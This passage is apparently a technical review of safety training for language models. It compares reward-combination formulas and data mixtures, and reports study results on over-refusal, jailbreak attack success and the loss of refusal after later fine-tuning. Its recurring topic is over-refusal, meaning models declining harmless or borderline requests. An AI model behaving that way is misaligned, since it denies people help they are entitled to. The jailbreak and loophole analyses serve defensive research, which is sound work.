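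GPT-2 and SmolLM2 are also a weak guide to current systems, since the largest model in the study has 1.7 billion parameters. On held-out comparisons, the mixed SmolLM2 models scored about 6 points below the average of the single-objective ones at 135 million parameters and 1 point below at 1.7 billion. GPT-2 showed no such trend. Over the same range, the mixed SmolLM2 models' accuracy rose from 15% to 69% on dangerous requests but only from 66% to 68% on XSTest prompts that deserve an answer. Increasing model size may therefore fix missing refusals sooner than over-refusal, although three sizes of one model family are thin evidence.

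Even when the mixed models ranked responses correctly, their scores clustered closer to zero. Bai and colleagues likewise found that reward models trained on a mixture were slightly underconfident. When a language model is later trained on these scores, its optimal response probabilities depend on exp(r/β), so halving every score has the same effect as doubling the penalty β. Comparing one reward model with two at the same β could therefore partly reflect a difference in how far each language model moved from its starting point.

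### Neurons that serve both objectives

Tanwar and Atanasova also looked inside the reward models for the cause of the conflict. In each single-objective model, they picked the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on that objective's data. The helpfulness and harmlessness sets overlapped by about 50% (the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either), compared with 30% for random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer.

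Setting the shared neurons to zero in the mixed models reduced accuracy by 10.0 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Doing the same to neurons from only one set reduced accuracy by at most 1.2 points. This shows that the shared neurons matter, but not that the objectives compete for them, because accuracy would also fall if both objectives used the same neurons without conflict.

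To test for competition, the researchers copied the shared neurons' activations into the mixed model, once from the helpfulness-only model and once from the harmlessness-only model. They scored a task +1 if both changes moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. Harmlessness tasks averaged −0.50, compared with +0.38 for random neurons, which supports the idea of competition. Helpfulness tasks averaged −0.04, compared with +0.09 for random neurons, so the evidence there is weak.

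### Ways to combine two scores

Separate reward models avoid this competition, but reinforcement learning needs a single reward for each response. Let R be the helpfulness score and C the harmfulness score, which is the safety score with its sign reversed.

The simplest reward is a weighted sum, R − νC, where the developer chooses ν before training. Lowering the cost C raises the reward even if the response is already safe.

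**Threshold.** For Llama 2, released in 2023, Meta trained a helpfulness reward model and a safety reward model that each gave a score between 0 and 1. The reward was

- the safety score, if Meta had tagged the prompt as safety-related or the safety score was below 0.15;
- the helpfulness score otherwise.

Meta then converted the result to log-odds and rescaled it. Under this rule, a response to an untagged prompt gets no extra reward for safety once its safety score passes 0.15.

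**Adaptive multiplier.** *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) treats safety as a limit on average cost. A limit needs a meaningful zero, which ordinary comparisons cannot supply, because adding 10 to every score leaves all the differences unchanged. The team therefore asked annotators to label each response safe or harmful as well as to rank the pair. Their cost model minimizes

−log σ(C_worse − C_better) − log σ(s_worse · C_worse) − log σ(s_better · C_better),

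where "worse" means more harmful, and s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a safe one. The first term teaches the ranking, and the other two push harmful responses above zero and safe ones below it.

The language model then trains on the reward (R − λC)/(1 + λ), minus a KL penalty. After each update, the multiplier changes by the rule

ln λ_new = ln λ + α · λ · (average C + d),

where α sets the speed and −d is the highest average cost allowed. With α = 0.01 and λ = 1, an average cost 2 points above the limit raises λ by about 2%, and an average 2 points below it lowers λ by about 2%. The team set the limit at 0 in the first round of training and at −3 in the next two.

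Rule-based rewards, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, add written rules to a helpfulness reward model. The total reward is R + Σ wᵢφᵢ, where R is the helpfulness model's score and φᵢ is a grading model's estimate of the probability that a statement about the response is true, such as "the response contains harmful instructions" or "the response lectures the user." Developers fit the weights wᵢ so that good example responses score above bad ones. Later safe-completion rewards also give credit for help within safety limits.

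### One pair of responses under each formula

In an example from the *Safe RLHF* (2024) conference slides, a user asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and the other begins to explain. The explanation ranks higher on helpfulness, but the refusal ranks higher on harmlessness and overall.

Suppose the refusal has a helpfulness score of −1 and a cost of −4, and the explanation has a helpfulness score of 3 and a cost of 2. These numbers are invented. For the threshold rule, a cost C becomes a safety score of σ(−C), and the table shows log-odds without Meta's rescaling. For the rule-based reward, the statement that a response contains harmful instructions has a weight of −6, and the statement that it is a polite refusal has a weight of +1. The grader gives each statement a probability of 0.9 if it is true and 0 if it is false.

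| Formula | Reward for refusing | Reward for explaining | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, ν = 1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | Refusing |
| Weighted sum, ν = 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | Explaining |
| Threshold, tagged prompt | 4.0 | −2.0 | Refusing |
| Threshold, untagged prompt | −1.0 | −2.0 | Refusing |
| Adaptive multiplier, at λ = 3 | 2.75 | −0.75 | Refusing |
| Adaptive multiplier, at λ = 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.33 | Explaining |
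| Rule-based reward | −0.1 | −2.4 | Refusing |

With the adaptive multiplier, the explanation earns the higher reward whenever λ is below 2/3. The multiplier depends on the average cost across all prompts, so safe responses to other prompts can lower λ until training rewards a harmful response to this one. For example, nine responses with a cost of −4 and one with a cost of 20 average −1.6, which satisfies a limit of 0.

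Later methods address this weakness. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF has no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its constraint, and proposes a method that guarantees this with high probability. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), another successor, RAD, constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes replacing the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty.

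The threshold rule has a different weakness, which is that a small change in the safety score can change the reward sharply. If the explanation's cost were 1.5 instead of 2, its safety score would rise from 0.12 to 0.18. On an untagged prompt, the formula would then switch to the helpfulness score, and the reward for explaining would jump from −2 to 3.

The formulas also differ in how easily they cause over-refusal. Suppose the user asks how to kill a Python process and the cost model wrongly gives the harmless answer a cost of 1, while the helpfulness scores and the refusal's cost stay the same. The weighted sum with ν = 1 gives 3 for refusing and 2 for answering, so it rewards over-refusal. If the prompt is untagged, the error doesn't affect the threshold rule, which gives −1 for refusing and 3 for answering. If a filter had tagged the prompt because of the word "kill", the rule would give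 4 for refusing and −1 for answering. The rule-based reward favors the answer as long as the grader recognizes that the answer contains no harmful instructions.

A weighted sum can reward over-refusal even when the cost model classifies both responses correctly. If the answer's cost is −0.5, which counts as safe, and ν = 2, refusing scores 7 and answering scores 4. The refusal scores higher because its cost is further below zero, although both responses are acceptable.

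### Two reward models, one language model

All these methods train a single language model. In Safe RLHF, each reinforcement learning update moves the same weights in the direction

(∇ average R − λ ∇ average C) / (1 + λ),

apart from the KL penalty and a term that preserves earlier supervised training. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises a quantity fastest. If greater helpfulness and lower cost call for opposite changes to a weight, the two gradients partly cancel.

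Safe RLHF uses separate labels and reward models for helpfulness and safety, but it trains the language model on both together. Methods that skip reinforcement learning also train on both together. SafeDPO turns the constrained problem into supervised learning, and bi-factorial preference optimization (BFPO) puts both kinds of label into one supervised objective. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* instead describes a method that leaves the language model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model writes.

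### What Safe RLHF measured

Dai and colleagues started from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B and ran three rounds of training. In each round they collected new comparisons, trained a reward model and a cost model, and used both to train the language model. On their evaluation prompts, the share of responses that annotators labeled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%.

Helpfulness improved too. In human evaluations, the model's Elo rating, a measure of how often it wins comparisons, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which correspond to expected win rates of about 89% and 80% against the starting model. The combined system clearly worked, but it changed more than the number of reward models. From the second round on, researchers added prompts from their own attacks on the model, and each new round penalized distance from the previous round's model instead of the original.

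A narrower experiment compared the adaptive multiplier with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Every run used both a reward model and a cost model, and GPT-4 judged the results. Weights of at most 0.5 or at least 5 improved one objective but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better but still did worse than the adaptive multiplier.

This result supports adjusting λ during training, but it does not compare one reward model with two. It is also hard to reconcile with the theory, in which a fixed weight equal to the correct λ gives the same optimum. The best fixed weight may lie between the tested values, or adjusting λ may help when training stops before reaching the optimum. The strength of the KL penalty may also have differed between the runs. Safe RLHF divides the combined reward by 1 + λ, but the formula for the fixed-weight runs does not. Without that division,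 a weight of 100 would make the rewards so large that the KL penalty would have little effect.

The team also tried replacing the cost model with an ordinary safety classifier, which improved harmlessness much less. A classifier learns only whether a response is harmful, while the cost model also learns which of two harmful responses is worse. That ranking can guide the language model towards less harmful responses even when all its responses are still harmful.

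### Separate labels or one overall label

Dai and colleagues came closer to testing one reward model against two when they had annotators relabel the first-round responses with a single overall preference for each pair. They then trained a language model on these labels with conventional RLHF. Helpfulness improved notably, but harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF.

Part of the difference may come from the labels. Annotators agreed with each other on 69.0% of helpfulness judgments and 66.5% of safety judgments, but on only 61.7% of overall preferences. In quality checks, the researchers approved at least 90% of the separate labels and less than 80% of the overall ones. To give an overall preference, each annotator has to weigh helpfulness against harm, and people may reasonably weigh them differently. With separate labels, the developer makes that decision and can apply the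 same trade-off to every pair.

Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on a larger scale in *PKU-SAFERLHF*. They collected both separate and overall preferences for the same pairs of responses, and trained three Alpaca models built on successive generations of Meta's Llama. Each figure below is the trained model's win rate against its starting model. BeaverTails is an earlier dataset that also has separate labels.

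| Starting model | Objective | BeaverTails, separate labels | PKU-SafeRLHF, overall label | PKU-SafeRLHF, separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca1 | Helpfulness | 76.8% | 81.4% | 87.3% |
| Alpaca1 | Harmlessness | 83.7% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca2 | Helpfulness | 78.7% | 84.3% | 87.4% |
| Alpaca2 | Harmlessness | 63.8% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca3 | Helpfulness | 74.9% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| Alpaca3 | Harmlessness | 77.1% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

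On the new dataset, separate labels raised helpfulness by 3 to 6 points. They raised harmlessness by more than 5 points for two models but by only 0.4 for Alpaca1. The gains on both objectives suggest that the separate-label models did not simply refuse more.

However, Ji and colleagues used ordinary RLHF for the overall labels and Safe RLHF for the separate ones, so the separate-label models also had a cost model, safety labels for individual responses and an adaptive multiplier. A cleaner test would train two reward models on the separate labels, combine them with a fixed weight, and compare the result with one reward model trained on the same labels pooled.

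Data quality seems to matter at least as much as separating the labels. Models trained on BeaverTails with separate labels did worse in all six comparisons than models trained on the new dataset with one overall label. The new dataset has more varied prompts, fewer garbled responses and more consistent annotation.

### Exaggerated refusal

Neither comparison of separate and overall labels measured over-refusal directly. Dai and colleagues judged helpfulness and harmlessness on prompts drawn from 14 safety categories, open-source datasets and attacks on their own models. Large gains in helpfulness rule out a model that refuses everything, but not one that refuses many borderline prompts.

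Early in their project, Bai and colleagues saw exaggerated caution with a single reward model. Many of their models gave a stock response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. The team concluded that training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough. A short refusal earns a high harmlessness score and is easier to learn than a helpful answer.

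Their harmlessness comparisons made this worse, because they showed what to avoid but included few thoughtful replies to harmful requests. The team partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning, and suggested collecting comparisons in which people choose the best response instead of the more harmful one. Training a second reward model on the same harmlessness comparisons would not have solved the problem alone, because those comparisons would still have lacked good replies.

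## Mixing harmful and harmless requests in one training run

In joint training, the harmless examples keep the model useful and show it which requests not to refuse. Much of the over-refusal therefore depends on which harmless examples the developer picks.

### Why refusals alone do not set a boundary

If every training example is a harmful request followed by the same written refusal, a model can fit the examples perfectly by giving that refusal to every prompt. A model that refuses only harmful requests fits them equally well, so the training loss does not favor it.

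Adding harmless requests to the training run eliminates some of the wrong rules a model could learn for when to refuse. In the table below, the harmful examples all resemble "how do I kill a person", the ordinary ones resemble "how do I bake bread", and the borderline ones resemble "how do I kill a Python process".

| Rule the model could learn | Fits harmful examples alone | Still fits with ordinary prompts added | Still fits with borderline prompts added |
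|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | Yes | No | No |
| Refuse any prompt that contains "kill" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Refuse requests with a harmful purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Borderline prompts rule out only the shortcuts they contradict. A model could still learn to refuse any prompt containing "kill" unless it mentions a computer, and would then refuse a question about killing time at the airport.

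Fine-tuning usually starts from a model that already answers harmless requests, so it might learn to refuse only the harmful ones. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to rewrite harmful training prompts, removing the harm and keeping everything else. For example, a prompt about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally and securely.

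An "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which rarely refuses, declined 3.6% of these rewrites before fine-tuning. After supervised fine-tuning on refusals alone, it declined all of them, as well as 96.4% of much looser rewrites, such as a request to discuss how to obtain documents safely from an office.

The training loss in these experiments was

α · (loss on harmful prompts) + (1 − α) · (loss on harmless prompts),

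so refusals alone correspond to α = 1. At α = 0.2, the refusal rate fell to 71.4% on the close rewrites and 45.4% on the loose ones. The harmless examples helped most on prompts that were least like the harmful ones.

### What ordinary and borderline prompts add

In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three base models on a typical mixture of 20,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset and 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals. The two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, learned to reject more than 90% of harmful prompts, but they also refused more than 20% of borderline prompts. Both rates rose during training. In the early and middle phases, the smallest model had about a 10% probability of refusing even a question about how hurricanes form.

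Lu and colleagues explain this using gradients. Training a model to refuse a harmful prompt x also changes its chance of refusing another prompt x′, by an amount roughly proportional to K(x′, x). K measures how similarly the two prompts' outputs depend on the model's weights. If K is large, an update that raises refusal on x also raises it on x′. They measured K with 25 prompts of each type and found that it stayed high between harmful and borderline prompts throughout training. The analysis covers only the first token of the response, which is reasonable because many refusals begin with a stock phrase.

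As a hypothetical example of mixing, suppose that early in training, one refusal example raises the log-odds of refusal by 1 on harmful prompts, 0.8 on borderline prompts and 0.1 on ordinary ones. One example of answering a borderline prompt lowers the log-odds by 1 on borderline prompts, 0.8 on harmful ones and 0.1 on ordinary ones. One example of answering an ordinary prompt lowers them by 1 on ordinary prompts and 0.1 on the other two types.

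| Training examples | Harmful prompts | Borderline prompts | Ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful | +10 | +8 | +1 |
| 10 harmful, 10 ordinary | +9 | +7 | −9 |
| 10 harmful, 10 borderline | +2 | −2 | 0 |

Adding ordinary harmless prompts to the training mix keeps the model answering ordinary requests, but it still refuses borderline ones almost as often. Adding borderline prompts gets the model to answer those too, but removes most of the early gain in refusing harmful prompts. The model still learns to distinguish harmful prompts from borderline ones, though it needs more training to refuse the harmful ones as firmly. In real training, updates also shrink as the model learns its examples, so these numbers describe only the start of training.

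Lu and colleagues therefore add an earlier training stage that pushes the model's internal representations of harmful and borderline prompts apart. They report that the model over-refuses less and remains as safe. Because that stage trains on all 250 safe prompts from XSTest, only their other benchmarks can show whether the improvement generalizes.

Xue and colleagues compared the two kinds of harmless data directly. One mixture had about 22,000 ordinary Alpaca prompts and the other had 248 borderline prompts built from the harmful training set by the rewriting method. They detected refusals by key phrases and counted every other reply to a harmful prompt as a successful attack. These are the results for the uncensored Llama 3:

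| Harmless training data | Refusal, OR-Bench hard set | Refusal, grade-school math | Refusal, general user questions (Koala) | Attack success, SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before safety training) | 16.8% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 85.7% |
| About 22,000 ordinary prompts | 99.9% | 95.8% | 57.2% | 1.4% |
| 248 matched borderline prompts | 59.2% | 1.0% | 21.1% | 8.0% |

The matched prompts led to far less over-refusal with about one-ninetieth as many examples, but attack success rose by 6.6 points. A Qwen2.5 model showed the same pattern.

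The middle row is hard to explain, however, because a model just trained to answer thousands of ordinary instructions should not refuse nearly every math problem. Lu and colleagues used a similar number of Alpaca prompts and preserved their models' general ability. Different weights on the two parts of the loss, or a different number of updates, might explain the contrast. The comparison is good evidence that matched borderline prompts help, but ordinary prompts may help more than it suggests.

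### Jailbreaks and harmless prompts that look like them

A jailbreak is a prompt that disguises a harmful request, for instance as role play, to get past a model's refusals. For a model trained on jailbreaks, harmless requests with the same elaborate framing are also borderline prompts. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (Gupta, Shah and Zhang, 2026) compared training with and without such prompts in the mixture.

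The experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to refuse. The model wrote 64 responses to each of 5,000 jailbreaks from WildJailbreak, and three judge models voted on whether each response was harmful. The 2,388 jailbreaks that worked sometimes but not always became the training pool. For each one, the training target was a harmless response that the model had written. One version of the model was trained on the half of the pool that had worked most often, and another on a random half.

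The mixed versions were trained on the same jailbreaks in the same order, with a harmless prompt written in the style of a jailbreak after each one. The model itself also generated the answers to these harmless prompts. A control version was trained only on ordinary harmless prompts.

| Training of the 8B model | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Refusal, jailbreak-shaped harmless prompts (WildJailbreak) | Refusal, jailbreak-shaped harmless prompts (WildGuardMix) | Refusal, plain harmless prompts |
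|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 20.2% | 4.5% |
| Ordinary prompts only | 12.8% | 32.4% | 28.4% | 4.7% |
| Hardest jailbreaks only | 2.1% | 83.8% | 80.4% | 32.0% |
| Random jailbreaks only | 3.1% | 78.6% | 74.3% | 35.7% |
| Hardest jailbreaks, mixed 1:1 | 5.1% | 49.0% | 51.2% | 14.3% |
| Random jailbreaks, mixed 1:1 | 7.9% | 30.0% | 39.8% | 16.7% |

Mixing raised attack success from 2.1% to 5.1% with the hardest jailbreaks and from 3.1% to 7.9% with random ones. Refusal of harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks fell from 74–84% to 30–51%. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama, attack success also rose by 2 to 6 points, and refusal of these harmless prompts fell from 90–94% to 52–72%.

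This design isolates the effect of the added prompts better than most, because the harmful examples do not change. Extra training alone is unlikely to explain the result, even though mixing doubled the number of examples. A control model trained on twice as many ordinary prompts still refused 24% to 31% of the jailbreak-shaped prompts, slightly more than the starting model did.

Gupta and colleagues argue that the mixed models offer a better trade-off than the harmful-only ones. On WildJailbreak, if every failed attack counts as a refusal, the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones (Youden's J) is 14 and 18 points for the harmful-only models, and 46 and 62 for the mixed ones. The starting model scores 66, so by this measure none of the trained models separated harmful from harmless prompts better than it did. Training had mostly made the models more cautious, and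 mixing in harmless requests undid much of that caution.

The gain in safety was also uneven. On WildGuardMix, another collection of jailbreaks, the starting 8B model had an attack success rate of 3.2%. The rate fell to 2.9% for the first mixed model but rose to 4.4% for the second.

In the mixed runs, training on the hardest jailbreaks gave lower attack success but more over-refusal. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a random selection, which includes easier prompts, may teach finer distinctions. They did not test mixing jailbreaks with ordinary harmless prompts, but they argue that such prompts would not help because over-refusal occurs on prompts that look like jailbreaks. Xue and colleagues' results support that view.

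### When harmless data weakened safety

In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) give the opposite advice, to keep safe data out of safety training. They built Egida, a collection of 2,949 dangerous requests expanded with jailbreak templates to 61,830 prompts. They then used DPO to train four models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families to prefer safe answers written by another model over their own unsafe ones.

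In an additional experiment, they mixed in general preference data at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the total. Every mixture had a higher attack success rate than Egida alone, and they reached the same conclusion when they compared runs with equal numbers of harmful examples. Adding general data therefore seems to have weakened refusal, beyond any effect of replacing harmful examples within a fixed total.

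This agrees with the drawback that Gupta and colleagues measured. The disagreement is over whether the benefits of mixing outweigh it. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues report over-refusal only for the runs without general data, so their experiment cannot show whether mixing would have reduced over-refusal. The general data they added were also ordinary preference pairs, which leave borderline refusals mostly unchanged in the invented example above.

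The harmful-only runs show that training on harmful prompts need not cause much over-refusal. With up to about 6,500 examples, refusal rates on OR-Bench stayed fairly stable in three of the four models, but in Llama-3.1-70B they climbed above 20% by about 4,000 examples. Most of the safety gain came from the first 2,000 examples.

Larger runs, which added jailbreak prompts from other collections, had more varied effects. At 50,000 examples, Llama-3.1-8B refused up to 35% of OR-Bench's main set and 70% of its hard set, while Qwen-2.5-72B's refusal rates did not change. Gupta and colleagues saw a much larger increase in over-refusal with about 1,200 jailbreaks. Their supervised fine-tuning had no reference-model penalty, which could explain part of the difference. The learning rates also differed, by a factor of 1,000 for the 8B models, though the two teams did not train the same set of weights.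 A developer who stops early and uses a method that changes the model less may need fewer borderline prompts than one who trains heavily on jailbreaks.

### How much the loss function matters

The same mixture can produce very different models under different losses. An older example comes from Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, who introduced the BFPO method. It takes pairs in which one response is more helpful than the other and each has a label of safe or unsafe. Let h be the log-odds of the more helpful response over the less helpful one, measured relative to the reference model:

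h = log [π(y_more | x) / π_ref(y_more | x)] − log [π(y_less | x) / π_ref(y_less | x)].

BFPO minimizes the average of (h − g/β)², where β is the penalty strength and

g = 3/2 · S_more − 1/2 · S_less − 1/2.

S is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one. The sign of g determines which response training favors, and its size determines by how much.

| More helpful response | Less helpful response | g | Training favors |
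|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 1 | The more helpful one, strongly |
| Safe | Safe | 0.5 | The more helpful one |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −0.5 | The less helpful one |
| Unsafe | Safe | −1 | The less helpful one, strongly |

Helpfulness counts in a response's favor only if the response is safe. If both are unsafe, the less helpful one does less damage.

Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, an open base model, on 30,000 helpfulness pairs and 30,000 safety pairs. For comparison, they trained on the same pooled pairs without BFPO's labels, once with DPO and once with identity preference optimization (IPO), which has a squared loss like BFPO's. In the pooled data, the preferred response was the more helpful one in helpfulness pairs and the safer one in safety pairs. Helpfulness below is a win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, and harmless generations are the share of responses to harmful prompts that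 a classifier judged harmless.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmless generations |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only, DPO | 11.0% | 62.9% |
| Safety data only, DPO | 4.3% | 96.9% |
| Pooled data, DPO | 14.7% | 39.7% |
| Pooled data, IPO | 13.2% | 89.8% |
| Both datasets, BFPO | 13.3% | 95.2% |

Changing the loss from DPO to IPO raised harmless generations by 50 points on the same data, and BFPO added only 5 more. Mixing the datasets was not the main problem in this comparison, since two of the three methods that trained on both gave good results.

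One possible reason is that IPO trains h toward 1/(2β) and then stops, while DPO's loss, −log σ(βh), keeps falling as h grows. At IPO's target, DPO's gradient is still about three quarters of its initial strength, so DPO can move the model much further from the reference on pairs the model already ranks correctly. However, this does not explain why pooled data gave fewer harmless generations than helpfulness data alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the pooled model learned mostly from the helpful data, but a model that ignored the safety data should have matched the helpfulness-only one.

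Part of the explanation may be that the helpfulness-only row shows results for Zephyr, a model that another team had already released. Zephyr's earlier supervised stage had no safety data, and its developers did not limit training to selected layers the way Zhang and colleagues did. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained Zephyr further on about 1,500 harmful prompts. DPO and IPO reached nearly equal rates of harmless generations, 74.4% and 72.8%, and BFPO reached 88.8%. The large gap between DPO and IPO in the first experiment may therefore depend on the mixture, the length of training or both.

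When both responses are safe, BFPO has the same target as IPO, 0.5/β. Zhang and colleagues treated all the helpfulness data as safe, so the two losses differ only on the safety pairs. BFPO also draws equal numbers of examples from the helpfulness and safety datasets for every update. Without this balancing or the constant −1/2 in g, 88.8% of BFPO's generations were harmless, close to IPO's 89.8%. Adding only the balancing raised BFPO's figure to 92.9% but lowered helpfulness from 15.6% to 12.8%.

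Penalty strength (β) mattered more than either change. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 cut BFPO's harmless generations to 81.5% and its helpfulness to 6.4%. All the methods in the main comparison used 0.01, which may have suited some better than others. None of these tests included borderline prompts, so the ranking provides little evidence about over-refusal.

### Agents that have to stop or continue

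An agent that operates a computer has a third option besides completing a task and refusing it, which is to avoid the danger and carry on. Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, trained Qwen3.5-9B for all three in one supervised run. The data were recordings of mouse and keyboard actions:

- 2,199 recordings of ordinary tasks completed successfully;
- 460 of harmless tasks with a hazard added, such as a deceptive pop-up or a fake website, in which the agent avoided the hazard and finished the task;
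- 81 of refusals, for harmful instructions or tasks with no safe way to finish.

The recordings with hazards are the agent's equivalent of borderline prompts, because they look dangerous but the agent should still help. Kang and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the mixture while keeping the number of training steps the same. OSWorld measures success on ordinary computer tasks. OS-BLIND tests the agent with harmless-sounding instructions in situations where following them leads to harm, and attack avoidance is the share of cases that end without harm.

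| Training data | Task success, OSWorld | Attack avoidance, OS-BLIND |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 5.0% |
| Ordinary tasks | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and hazards | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary tasks, with more refusals in place of hazards | 43.2% | 66.7% |
| All three | 49.7% | 66.3% |

Removing the 81 refusals, only 3% of the recordings, cut attack avoidance from 66.3% to 13.0%. Without them, the agent had almost no examples of when to stop. Replacing the hazard recordings with more refusals left attack avoidance about the same but lowered task success by 6.5 points. Dropping the hazard recordings without replacing them lowered task success by 1.2 points, a difference of a handful of tasks that could be chance.

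Kang and colleagues acknowledge that attack avoidance is an imperfect measure of safety, because an agent scores equally well whether it works around the danger, refuses, or fails at the task by accident. An agent that refuses everything would do badly on OSWorld, but OSWorld's tasks contain no added hazards. Neither benchmark measures how often the agent abandons a harmless task that only looks risky, and the hazard recordings should matter most for that kind of over-refusal. A set of hazard tasks kept out of training and scored for both safety and completion would measure it.

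Kang and colleagues then ran reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks alone. Task success rose to 54.2% and attack avoidance fell slightly to 64.3%, so after that amount of further training the model still had most of the refusal behavior from the mixed run.

### Variation between training runs

Most of these comparisons used one training run per mixture, so some of the differences may come from chance. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this variation in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They took 75 one-billion-parameter base models, three pretrained on each of 25 datasets. They gave every base model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. Each model then answered each of 3,212 jailbreaks 20 times.

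For every jailbreak, they calculated how often each model failed to refuse, and then correlated these rates between models after correcting for sampling noise.

| What the two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 |
| Only the pretraining dataset | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

The jailbreaks that work on a model depend much more on its individual pretraining run than on its pretraining data. Of 91 jailbreak templates, the same one was most effective against both models in 67% of pairs that shared a base model, but in only 27% of pairs that shared just the pretraining dataset.

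The pretraining dataset explained 49% of the variation in how often models broke on average, the individual pretraining run 32%, and the order of examples in safety training 19%. These shares are imprecise, with a range of 12% to 70% for the pretraining dataset.

Chang and colleagues also replaced the safety examples in supervised fine-tuning with the same number from other public sources, using three of the base models. The difference in correlation between models that shared a base model and models that shared only a pretraining dataset hardly changed, at 0.178 compared with 0.175. The variation between pretraining runs therefore does not depend on one particular safety dataset. The correlations measure only how similar the models were to each other, so the choice of safety data could still affect how often they refuse.

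Measured with the raw refusal labels, a model's average refusal rate typically differed by 3.4 points from the average for its pretraining dataset. If the order of examples accounts for 19% of the total variation, changing the order alone would typically shift a model's rate by about 2 points. That is close to the 3-point rise in attack success that Gupta and colleagues found when they mixed in harmless prompts with the hardest jailbreaks. However, the models in the two studies are very different, and rates near zero usually vary less.

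The rise is still probably real, because it appeared in all four of their comparisons, with two models and two selections of jailbreaks. Over-refusal fell by 22 to 49 points, which is far too much for this kind of variation to explain. The 1-point and 2-point differences in the BFPO and computer-use experiments are much less certain. Gupta and colleagues compared mixtures on one starting model, which removes the variation between pretraining runs. But repeating the comparison on several independently pretrained models would show whether the size of the effect depends on the pretraining run.

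## Training safety and helpfulness one after the other

Kang and colleagues trained their computer-use agent further on ordinary tasks, and it kept most of its refusal behavior. Many other models have lost theirs in a similar second stage. A second stage is more likely to overwrite what the first one taught if no penalty limits how much the model changes. It can also build on the first stage, as when a model that already recognizes harmful requests learns to refuse them. The same stage can affect skills differently, so a model may learn to refuse but lose the habit of reasoning at length.

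### Ordinary training after safety training

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusal. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, which OpenAI and Meta had already trained for safety, for one epoch on Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions. GPT-4 then scored the models' replies to harmful requests from 1 to 5. The share of replies with the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Adding 250 safety examples to GPT-3.5 Turbo's fine-tuning data reduced its share only to 21.8%, and adding 1,000 gave a similar 22.1%.

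Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, repeated the experiment on newer models and varied how much of the model the second stage could change. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on Alpaca, with general knowledge measured by the multiple-choice test MMLU:

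| Second stage | Attack success | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| 100 examples, full fine-tuning | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| 5,000 examples, full fine-tuning | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8% | 65.3% |

Full fine-tuning also severely damaged the model's general knowledge. After 5,000 examples it scored 28% on MMLU, where guessing would give 25%. A developer who checked capability would not have released that model, so the LoRA rows are probably a better guide to practice. In those runs, the model still refused after a short second stage but not after a long one.

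More safety training in the first stage reduced the loss of refusal in the second but did not prevent it. Guo and colleagues trained one version of Llama on 256 additional safety examples and another on about 10,000. Both started with an attack success rate of 0%. Full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples raised the rate to 85.7% for the version trained on 256 safety examples and 59.6% for the other. A perfect safety score after the first stage is therefore a poor predictor of how much refusal will survive the second.

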